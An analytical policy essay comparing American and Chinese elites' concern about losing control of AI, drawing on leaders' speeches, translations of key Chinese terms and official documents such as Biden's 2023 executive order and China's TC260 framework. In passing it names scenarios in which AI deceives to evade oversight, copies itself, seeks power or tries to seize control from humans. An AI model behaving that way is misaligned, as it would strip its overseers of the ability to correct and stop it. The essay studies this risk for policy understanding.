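# How Seriously American and Chinese Leaders Take the Risk of Losing Control of AI: The Assessments and Their Evidence

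## What is being compared, and whose views count

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and leading scientists in both countries have warned that these systems could one day act beyond human control. Since 2024 many analysts have said that China's leaders take this danger more seriously than America's do. Shortly before that, the usual judgment was the opposite. For example, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security in Washington thought that people in China voiced worries about advanced AI less often than people in the West (Henshall and Gordon, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*).

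The question matters because each country's policy depends partly on what it believes about the other. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, Brian Tse describes an argument he hears across American policy and technology circles, that China does not care about AI safety and so American restraint would only forfeit America's lead. Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI from Beijing and Singapore, rejects the premise about China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) says he often hears a longer version, in which America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes control, but can do so only if China does too, and China won't, so America cannot slow down.

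### The claim and its weaker forms

The strong form of the claim is that leaders in Beijing now fear losing control of AI more than leaders in Washington do. The "concern gap" is the supposed difference in how seriously the two countries' elites take that danger. The strong form is about what people believe, and it needs evidence from both capitals.

Many of the arguments made for this claim are weaker. A common one is only that Beijing talks about the danger more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI work, compiled statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) to make a case for cooperation. The compilation is a useful record of what Chinese officials have been willing to say, but it has no matching set of American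 statements, so it cannot show that Chinese officials say more than their American counterparts.

Another version of the claim is that concern is rising in Beijing while it has fallen in Washington. In *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), the consultancy Trivium China described a July speech by the Chinese leader as a change of tone, from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". On the American side, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, pointed to the administration's emphasis on AI's opportunities over its dangers and to the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both trends could be real and the strong claim still false, because concern in Beijing may have started low enough that it remains below Washington's.

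Some China specialists deny the strong form outright. The analyst Kyle Chan (2026) argues that neither Chinese political leaders nor the founders of Chinese AI companies describe superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and that Chinese policymakers worry more about political and social trouble. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) gives a different reason for doubt, which is that officials are confident that if a system went rogue, Beijing could shut it down, cut off the internet and round up those responsible. An official who believes this may have thought hard about runaway AI and still not fear it much.

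### Loss of control and its neighbours

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside effective human oversight and people cannot readily restore that oversight. The Chinese term is *shikong* (失控). Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, three Americans, two of them former national security officials, discussed the subject in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. They used nearly the same definition, describing systems that grow too autonomous and capable for people to reliably supervise and correct (*Ahead of Beijing*, 2026).

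That is a working definition, and the underlying concept is less settled than its popularity suggests. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reviewed how others use the term and found that most never define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so whether control has been lost depends on who is supposed to hold it and at what level. If a chatbot answers a forbidden question about Taiwan, the censor has lost control of it, but the user has got what he wanted. Chin and colleagues accept that, on their definition, people can lose control to quite ordinary AI and have done so for a long time. A definition that wide is of little use for comparing two governments, since nearly every AI rule in either country would count as evidence of concern.

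They also cite a more helpful proposal, which sorts cases by severity and persistence. An agent that an engineer can stop within a minute scores low on both, while a system that copies itself to other machines and resists shutdown scores high. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour by agents. The Chinese phrase covers many of the milder, easily stopped cases, but a reader who sees it in translation may picture only the severe, persistent ones.

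Tallies of "AI concern" often include worries other than loss of control. The closest is misuse, in which a person directs the harm. Remarks by two Chinese officials show the difference. In September 2026 Wang Lihong, of the cyberspace regulator, warned of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) that break out of test environments and attack real systems, which is loss of control. The same month the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Outlook India reports both remarks under the heading of AI escaping human control, but Chen's worry, at least as reported, is about a rival's powerful tool.

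Job loss is also different from loss of control, since a system that replaces an accountant is doing what its owner wants. The distinction matters for the count because Chinese anxiety about jobs has grown quickly. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie Endowment fellow on whose analysis much of this debate draws, says in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that it has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people and, as far as outsiders can tell, among senior officials. Some people in China are sceptical of AI itself, and those who think it is overhyped have less reason than most to expect it to escape human control. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, found people in media, policy and science who complain of hype and wasted money as well as labour and safety problems.

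Military accidents are also separate from loss of control. A weapon that mistakes its target, or a warning system that misleads a commander, may kill thousands even though the people involved can still switch the machine off. Censorship failures are separate as well, although China uses the same official word for them as for all the other risks.

### *Anquan* and "controllable"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, the prevention of accidents, and security, the defence against threats. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) often uses "safety/security" because the Chinese does not specify which is meant.

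Senior party leaders have said for years that China must ensure AI is *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控). One translator writes "safe, reliable and controllable", which sounds like a Californian AI laboratory's safety policy. Another writes "secure, dependable and under our control", which sounds like a purchasing rule based on distrust of foreign chips and software. Sheehan judged that the context favoured the second sense, of national security and sovereign control over the technology. An analyst who counts such phrases using the first translation will conclude that Chinese leaders were preoccupied with runaway AI long before Washington took any interest, but under the second translation the same speeches are not evidence of that concern.

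*Kekong*, "controllable", has several meanings, as *anquan* does. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among them. She finds *shikong*, "loss of control", more telling. Xi used that word about AI in the speech, but she thinks it is unclear whether he meant what safety researchers call misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech pointed to a broader concern, preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI.

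Context sometimes shows, at least partly, whether a Chinese text means "safety" or "security". In July 2024 a major party document, the decision of the Third Plenum, called for oversight systems to ensure AI "safety", in the official English version. If the word were translated as "security", the clause might be about hackers. Sheehan noted that the clause appeared in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biosecurity, while chatbot content was covered in another section. This suggests that the clause was about large-scale accidents. But it also came directly after a call for stronger cybersecurity, and an official explainer discussed employment and privacy without mentioning extreme risks. A later article in the *People's Daily* did mention safety research on large models. In an interview, *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville 2024), Sheehan said that the party had mostly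 used the term to mean ideological and content security, and that its usage was now moving towards the Western one.

A year later the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, warned against reading too much into that movement. It examined a standard that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued in March 2025. The standard lists 31 safety and security risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and requires developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and refresh them monthly. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a much-praised AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standard. The two readings rest on different kinds of text, so they are less opposed than they seem. The plenum decision indicates which dangers the leadership groups with epidemics, but it is not proof of what Chinese companies actually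 check for. The standard indicates what a company must test before it can launch a chatbot, and cannot be taken as the limit of what the Politburo worries about.

Chinese and American experts also run into trouble with terminology in their unofficial talks. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, lists "terminology clarification" among the subjects of these talks, alongside loss of control.

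### Whose concern

"Beijing" and "Washington" are shorthand for many people. Here, "elite" means the people whose views can shape national AI policy. The layers of the American elite do not correspond neatly to those of the Chinese elite.

| Layer | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Top leader | Xi Jinping, with the Politburo | The president |
| Ministries and regulators | Cyberspace Administration, science and industry ministries, economic planner | Commerce (including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), Treasury, White House offices |
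| Military and security services | People's Liberation Army, Ministry of State Security | Pentagon, intelligence agencies |
| Legislators | National People's Congress, which follows the party's lead | Congress, which can pass, block or fund policy |
| Official advisers and scientists | Ministry expert committees, senior professors, heads of state-backed laboratories | Advisory bodies, university and independent researchers |
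| Company heads | Founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta |

On the bottom two rows, Sheehan observes that senior academics in China sit on government advisory bodies and officials consult them as policy takes shape. Chinese business leaders have less desire and less ability to steer public debate than American technology executives, who often dominate it. He offers a small piece of evidence for the academics' influence. In 2021 an expert committee of China's science ministry wrote that AI must always remain under human control, and two years later Xi's initiative on global AI governance repeated the idea in almost the same words. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies helped to spread the idea of a race with China after 2017.

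Comparing people by job title can therefore mislead. American company heads look far more worried than their Chinese counterparts, but Chinese company heads have little public voice, and their silence is poor evidence that they are calm. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet to "control, not consent". Professors in the two countries may look alike, though the Chinese professors may have helped shape the rules.

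The generalisation has exceptions, and Sheehan supplied some of them himself. His Carnegie Endowment (2024) study of Chinese regulation found that companies had persuaded regulators to replace the word "deepfakes" with the less ominous "deep synthesis". He told Colville that other parts of the bureaucracy, concerned about the economy, had made the internet regulator soften its rules on generative AI. American executives do not always get their way either. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, and within days House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) describes divided Chinese reactions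 to the same proposal, with scorn from the foreign ministry and state media, scepticism in the wider technology world, and growing worry among some influential advisers.

The evidence is thinnest for the top row, which readers probably most want to know about. Asked what China's leaders understand about AI, Sheehan told Colville, "we don't really know". Analysts infer it from the views of the scientists those leaders consult. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* defends this method by arguing that not all Chinese policy comes from Xi and that intellectuals inspire and frame much of it. That is a fair point, but an adviser's lecture shows only what a leader has heard, not whether it persuaded him.

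### Four things an assessment may measure

Analysts who agree on which danger, which word and which person they are discussing can still measure four different things: whether that person understands the risk, whether he says it worries him, how he ranks it against his other aims, and what he would give up to reduce it.

Awareness comes first because the rest depend on it. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) history of China's AI policy, the country's leaders thought of AI in an earlier phase chiefly as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition. Such applications do not raise fears of losing control. Outsiders can test awareness to some degree in conversation. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that Americans should not simply believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk "very seriously", but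 that a long exchange usually reveals whether the other side has given it real thought. He adds that such thought does not guarantee action.

Stated concern is the easiest of the four to collect and to fake. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in 2023, but Sheehan pointed out at the time of his 2024 survey that the document imposed no new duties and that signing it kept China's seat in international talks. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also in the DigiChina forum, thinks leaders have a newer motive to express concern as Chinese models approach the frontier, because they gain by showing that they share the worries of foreign audiences and markets. American statements are open to the same suspicion. Many of the Chinese sceptics in Sheehan and Zhuang's account doubted the motives of Anthropic's chief executive more than his reasoning.

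The two countries may give the risk different priority even where their experts agree about it. Tse told CNA, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that Chinese and American experts largely see the same risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised". Chinese policy advisers like to quote an old party line, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." According to Chan, Chinese companies and officials think rapid self-improvement by AI is still far off, so they can put other business first without being indifferent to the risk.

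The most demanding test of how seriously leaders take the risk is what they would give up to reduce it, but this test is hard to apply fairly. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) contrasts Beijing's refusal of an American-led slowdown with the updated AI risk framework it had just released. A slowdown would demand far more of China than a framework does, but the refusal doesn't show that Beijing dismisses the risk. The proposal also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and a government could fear runaway AI and still refuse those terms. American willingness to slow down is conditional and does not yet amount to a commitment. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make a slowdown acceptable, and none of them had a clear answer.

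The comparison depends heavily on these choices, as an invented example shows. In each country, three layers each receive a score from 0 to 10 for stated concern and a share of influence over policy.

| Layer | China, concern | US, concern | China, influence | US, influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top leader | 6 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Scientists | 7 | 7 | 40% | 10% |
| Company heads | 2 | 8 | 10% | 40% |

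America leads 5.7 to 5.0 on a plain average, but China leads 6.0 to 4.9 when each layer is weighted by its influence, even though the views are the same. If the same people were asked what they would give up, the scores, from leader to company heads, might be 1, 2 and 1 in China and 1, 2 and 4 in the United States, where a few companies have delayed products at their own expense. With the same weights, America would lead again, 2.3 to 1.4. An analyst who looked only at the two leaders would report a Chinese lead of four points in stated concern and no difference in willingness to make sacrifices.

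## What top leaders have said in public

The top leader's public statements are the easiest evidence of concern to collect, but they reach outsiders differently in the two countries. Xi Jinping reads texts that party drafters have prepared, often to a closed meeting. The public then gets an official summary (a readout) or a version that a party journal prints months later. American presidents give prepared speeches too, but many of Donald Trump's best-known remarks on AI are answers to reporters or posts on social media. A fair comparison has to consider the audience, which danger the leader named, and what else he wanted to say that day.

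### Before 2025

Xi first brought AI to the Politburo in October 2018, at a study session, where the party's top leaders hear an expert lecture and then guidance from Xi. He told them to assess and guard against AI's potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and keep the technology "safe, reliable and controllable". The readout gives no example of such a risk and is mostly about basic research and industrial upgrading. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, describes the session as a call for AI's healthy development.

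Joe Biden came close to naming loss of control in two remarks in 2023, but he talked more often about misuse. In June he told graduating officers at the Air Force Academy that he had met leading AI scientists and that some of them were very worried about AI overtaking human thinking and planning, though he was passing on their fear. In September he told the UN General Assembly that people must govern the technology and not let it govern them. He had been less specific in April, when a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous and he answered that it remained to be seen, but it could be. When he signed his executive order on AI that October, he dwelt on deepfakes, including one of himself, and his 2024 address to the General Assembly listed deepfakes, disinformation, new pathogens and bioweapons.

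A Chinese diplomat was blunter than either leader. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the world must stop AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse" and that mankind must keep the ability "to press the stop button at critical moments", in the translation MIRI quotes. Ambassadors work from instructions, so Beijing was willing to have such language used abroad. Xi did not use similar language until much later.

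As a candidate, Trump sounded more alarmed about AI than Biden did. In February 2024 he told Fox Business that it was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" and that there was no real solution. He was worried about forgery, and gave the example of a fake video in which he endorsed a product. In June he told the podcaster Logan Paul that the technology was alarming and that America had to stay ahead of China in it.

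### 2025

In his farewell address on 15 January 2025, Biden called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time and warned that without safeguards it could threaten rights, privacy, jobs and national security. He also said that America, not China, must lead in AI.

Six days later Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice premier and a member of the party's top leadership, spoke to foreign executives and ministers at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He compared AI to a car on a highway, whose driver can't press the accelerator with confidence unless he trusts the brakes. Analysts quote the line as evidence of caution, and it is, but Ding also presented safety as a condition of speed. He said that if "this reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", which MIRI defines as a blatant, severe and ignored threat. The danger he described there comes from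 rivalry between states. He proposed rules under the United Nations as the remedy, and spent much of the rest of his appearance defending free trade.

Vice President JD Vance opened his speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the subject of an earlier summit. He later said that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", but added that this did not mean dismissing all safety concerns. He focused on the dangers of heavy regulation, ideological bias in AI systems and authoritarian governments' use of the technology. The speech was partly a trade complaint, since much of his audience came from the European governments whose rules he was attacking.

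The Politburo held its second session on AI on 25 April 2025, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Xi then said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines. The readout's headline instead stresses self-reliance, practical applications and "healthy and orderly development" (*At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank).

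Specialists disagreed about what this readout showed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, in the DigiChina forum on the session, called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that safety got a whole paragraph, when such documents usually give it a sentence or two. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed since 2018. She found no mention of large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across most tasks), and she noted that Zheng's field was computer vision and pattern recognition, an older branch of AI than the one then booming. Triolo thought the leadership probably did see an existential threat in falling behind the United States.

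Singer is right about the tone of Xi's remarks, and Toner is right about their content. The word "unprecedented" was new, but Xi also applied it to the opportunities, and he did not describe any specific scenario. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible that the session had covered the most extreme risks, but said nobody outside could confirm it.

Vance took up the subject again in May, in an interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*. He said he had read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario in which AI systems slip out of their makers' control. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause development if things looked dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then end up enslaved to AI that Beijing controlled. The interview suggests that he had thought about runaway AI, which was not evident from the Paris speech, but that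 he feared China more.

At a Washington event on 23 July, Trump declared that America would win the AI race, and compared the technology to a newborn baby that politics and foolish rules must not stop from thriving. Three days later, China's premier, Li Qiang, opened the World AI Conference, an annual government-sponsored event in Shanghai. He said that AI's "risks and challenges" had drawn wide attention and that society urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development with security. He also said that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and that China faced a shortage of chips and limits on exchanges of talent, according to *China calls for global AI cooperation*, a press report archived by News Sniffer.

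That report, like the Agence France-Presse story that SpaceDaily carried, also contains a sentence about the "potential loss of technological control". The reporters wrote the sentence as background on AI, but someone searching the coverage quickly could easily mistakenly attribute the phrase to Li.

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI could be one of the great things ever but could also be dangerous. He said this while proposing to use AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons.

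### Two speeches in January 2026

Xi gave two speeches that month in which he reportedly warned of technology getting out of control, and both have a complicated paper trail.

He delivered the first to provincial and ministerial officials at the Central Party School on 20 January. *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in Malaysia's *The Star*, reports, citing state media, that he warned China must not let AI "spiral out of control". It also reports that he called AI part of an "epoch-making" revolution, as transformative as the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and told officials to act early and prudently. According to Trivium China, the state news agency Xinhua disclosed four days after the session that the balance between AI development and its security risks had featured prominently.

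The party journal *Qiushi* printed a text of the speech on 30 April, and neither phrase is in it. *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence, as one of two examples of how China's situation is changing. The other is a shrinking and ageing population. Xi says AI promotes development in many areas and also brings "some potential hidden dangers" (一些潜在隐患). The rest of the speech concerns five-year plans, manufacturing, local officials who chase showy projects, and corruption. The mildest and the strongest accounts of what Xi told his officials about AI that day both come from official Chinese media. *Qiushi* may have printed a trimmed version, or Xinhua may have drawn on remarks from another part of the session.

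Xi gave the second speech on 30 January, at a Politburo session on "future industries", which include quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces as well as AI in robots. The official summary came out the next day, and CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* translates it in full. The summary's only mention of danger is an instruction to "guard against related risks". *Qiushi* published a fuller text, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026), about four months later. In it, Xi names the risks: technology out of control (技术失控), breakdowns in ethics and misuse of data. He asks officials to prepare for them through monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

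He also told the officials that they could not govern new fields like blind men feeling an elephant, and had to study the technology. This is the clearest sign in these texts that Xi thinks his own officials know too little about new technology. The warning about control is less clear because it covers every future industry, so it applies as much to a gene-editing accident as to a disobedient AI agent.

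### Xi's two speeches in July 2026

On 8 July Xi spoke to the country's scientists and engineers at a meeting that combined an awards ceremony with the assemblies of the two national academies. Trivium China highlighted his warning of an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" and called it a rhetorical escalation. Xinhua's English account of the speech, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), does not include the phrase. The account mentions AI once, in a list of fields for major national projects. Near the end, Xi briefly called for clearer ethical standards and better monitoring of risks from science and technology in general. He spent far more time on self-reliance, gaps in original research, young talent and wasteful spending.

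Trivium reasonably infers that Xi thinks something is now going wrong, since a danger that is becoming more apparent has in some sense arrived. But "double-edged sword" is a stock phrase for anything with a good and a bad side, and it doesn't specify whether the bad side is job losses, fraud, American hacking tools or systems that disobey.

Nine days later Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance there in person. He was addressing foreign delegations as well as the Chinese public. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he urged countries to share open-source technology, keep AI secure and controllable, respect the diversity of civilisations, and build global rules with the United Nations in an important role. Near the start he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". On security and control,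 he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". In the next sentence he complained about countries that stretch the idea of national security, evidently referring to American export controls.

Xi mentioned loss of control (*shikong*) only once, in the closing passage of his speech. In the official English version, as quoted by MIRI, he said that with AI advancing so fast the world must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese text, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), this is the last of three parallel clauses, after one on setting AI's direction and one on calibrating regulation. It takes up 13 of the speech's roughly 2,000 characters. By contrast, Xi devoted a full paragraph to new offers for developing countries, including 5,000 training places and an AI weather-warning system for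 30 states.

The English version also makes China sound more safety-minded than the Chinese does. In English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". In Chinese, Xi said that China has always given equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). The familiar formula *anquan, kekao, kekong* became "safe, secure and controllable", apparently because *anquan* was translated as both "safe" and "secure" while *kekao* ("reliable") was left out.

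Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, called the closing line Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She reads his January warning to the Politburo as being about future technologies in general. The *New York Times* quotation from the Party School is harder to reconcile with her claim, because in that account the technology is AI. If the quotation is accurate, Xi warned Chinese officials about losing control of AI six months before he raised it at the World AI Conference.

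In the speech, Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险), roughly those that arise inside the technology and those that follow from its use. Arcesati, who was unsure whether Xi meant misalignment, thought "inherent" might refer to flaws in how models are built, which would bring his concern closer to that of AI safety researchers. She found a similar ambiguity in reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models, which could reflect fear of misaligned systems or fear of leaking know-how.

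Xiaomeng Lu wrote that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only dutifully, but that it was prominent in this speech, a few days after Xi had discussed it in more substance before the scientists. She saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and left open whether it was "strategic or opportunistic". Part of the shift is older than her account implies. The April 2025 readout already included monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and Xi mentioned all three again in January. The new element in July was the word *shikong* ("loss of control"), applied to AI in front of foreigners.

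Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected tighter regulation in China, with more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. She also noted that Xi renewed China's commitment to open source, although releasing models becomes riskier as they grow more powerful. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall every copy. Xi's commitment therefore suggests that loss of control is not his first concern, since a government that put it first would hesitate to promote such releases. Schaefer attributes his support for open source to the rare chance that cheap open models give China to make other countries depend on its technology.

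The speech's imagery fits her reading. Three years after Zhang Jun spoke of a runaway wild horse, Xi described AI as a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

### Trump in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly backed slower AI development. When reporters asked Trump about this on 13 September at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he said that "negative forces" were raising things that should not be raised, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He did not explain who they were. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, but America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI, wins."

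The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. Neither "hoax" nor "extinction" appears in his remarks or the post as WYSO quotes them, though some accounts say he called fears of human extinction a hoax. He dismissed the warnings in general and attacked the people giving them.

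News coverage changed as Trump's statements did. On the Sunday, Duster's (2026) report for National Public Radio, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, described him as "not against some guardrails". By Monday, Scripps News had published *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026). Each is a defensible account of what he had most recently said.

Trump softened his position in November. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* describes his interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, in which he was asked whether America should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China. He said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them. But he did not want rules that would leave America in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions.

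That last claim is wrong. When the Chinese company Zhipu sought a stock-market listing in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the burden of half a dozen or more AI regulations, The Star reported. Those rules are restrictions, though they deal more with information control and data protection than with losing control of AI. A president who believes his rival has no restrictions will see every American safeguard as a handicap, so the mistake could affect what he is willing to do, however worried he is.

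Trump repeated his softer position later that month at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, China. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, he said of AI, "We have to watch it," and added that people must be careful with it and also cherish it. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that he did not identify. He has also said that America opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it.

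### How much weight speeches can bear

A single remark by Trump is weak evidence of his views, because he tailors what he says to his audience and his position on guardrails changed overnight in September and again in November. The points he repeats are better evidence. In both the 2024 podcast and the *60 Minutes* interview, he acknowledged that AI has a dangerous side but said the United States needs to stay ahead of China. Vance expressed the same priorities more carefully in his interview.

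Xi's language, by contrast, changes too little. He used "safe, reliable and controllable" in 2018, in 2025 and again in 2026, though the technology had changed greatly. Because party drafters repeat set phrases so consistently, a new word from Xi means more than a new word from Trump. Someone chose *shikong* ("loss of control"), and others presumably approved it. The choice is evidence of what the party is now willing to say, but it does not show whether Xi himself is worried. None of the published texts describes how a system would escape control or what it might then do.

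Publication dates complicate any timeline of Xi's concern. The first summary of the 30 January session did not name the risks, but the text published months later did. An analyst writing in March would have wrongly concluded that Xi had not mentioned loss of control to the Politburo. Xi may also have mentioned it at the 2018 and 2025 sessions, for which the Xinhua reports remain the fullest public accounts.

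The foreign audience is another reason for doubt. Zhang spoke at the UN, Ding at Davos and Xi to an international conference, and all three coupled their warnings with appeals for global rules that would suit China. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum on the July speech, thought that much of it was addressed to developing countries and hardly any of it to Washington. But Xi has also given the warning to Chinese officials, which suggests that it is not only diplomacy. He warned the Politburo about technology getting out of control in a closed meeting half a year before the Shanghai conference, and state media reported a similar warning to provincial leaders ten days earlier. The strategic motive Lu describes may explain why Xi repeated the point in public and gave it more prominence, but not why he raised it at home first.

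Between 2023 and 2026, the American and Chinese presidents switched places in how directly they spoke about loss of control. By 2023, Biden had come closer to naming it than Xi had. Xi has since named it, but Trump has not. Much of this reversal came from an American election. Xi has added one word and some emphasis to a formula he was already using in 2018.

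## What official documents say about the risk

Officials in both countries have written about loss of control in more detail than their leaders have spoken about it, and often earlier. The documents differ greatly in authority. A decision by the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee commits the whole state, and an American executive order binds federal agencies until a president revokes it, but a standards committee's framework binds nobody. The most detailed Chinese passages on loss of control are in these non-binding frameworks.

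### Three texts in two weeks

On 18 October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum for countries in his Belt and Road programme. China asks developers in it to make AI more explainable and predictable and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Most of the short text is about other subjects, including developing countries' access to AI, respect for sovereignty and opposition to exclusive technology blocs. The initiative is a diplomatic proposal and imposes no duties, even in China.

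The phrase about human control came from the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, which an expert committee of the science ministry issued in September 2021. In that document, the phrase comes at the end of a list of people's rights to decline a service that uses AI, and to end an interaction with it or stop the system at any time. These are the rights of users of an ordinary product, and the committee did not describe a system that would resist being stopped.

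Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such threats were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time, had to report their safety tests to the government, including any on whether the model could replicate itself. Loss of control was a small part of a long order that dealt mostly with fraud, discrimination, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI.

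Two days later the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Because both governments signed the same text, it cannot show which was more worried. Their own texts from that fortnight allow a better comparison. Washington was ahead on paper, since its text covered deception and self-replication and included a reporting duty, while Beijing's stated a principle without saying what might threaten it.

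### The party's decision of July 2024

The Third Plenum decision has more authority than any other Chinese text discussed here. The Central Committee adopted it, and it sets tasks that ministries are supposed to finish by 2029. One task is to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

The paragraph that places AI safety near food, drugs and biosecurity opens with emergency command and disaster relief, and also covers workplace accidents. Officials handle most of these dangers by watching for early signs, issuing warnings and responding to emergencies. Xi called for the same measures for AI at the April 2025 Politburo session and has done so again since. AI safety's place among these dangers suggests that the leadership had begun to see AI as a possible cause of public emergencies, and had not left it entirely to the propaganda authorities.

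The Central Committee's mention of AI is weak evidence that it worries about losing control of the technology. The same paragraph covers hazards such as factory explosions, which do not involve a system escaping human control. The Committee did not describe any AI accident it had in mind.

### Three versions of one framework

Two months after the plenum, National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) described such an accident. The committee writes China's cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and has published a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures every September since 2024. The newsletter Geopolitechs argues in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that the regulator has avoided new binding rules since those on generative AI and keeps its influence through these yearly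 updates.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. The last is that AI may become uncontrollable in the future by acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and "attempting to seize control from humans". The framework classifies this as an ethical risk and lists it directly after changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education. The countermeasures for it are modest, mainly filters against discriminatory data and emergency controls for systems in key sectors.

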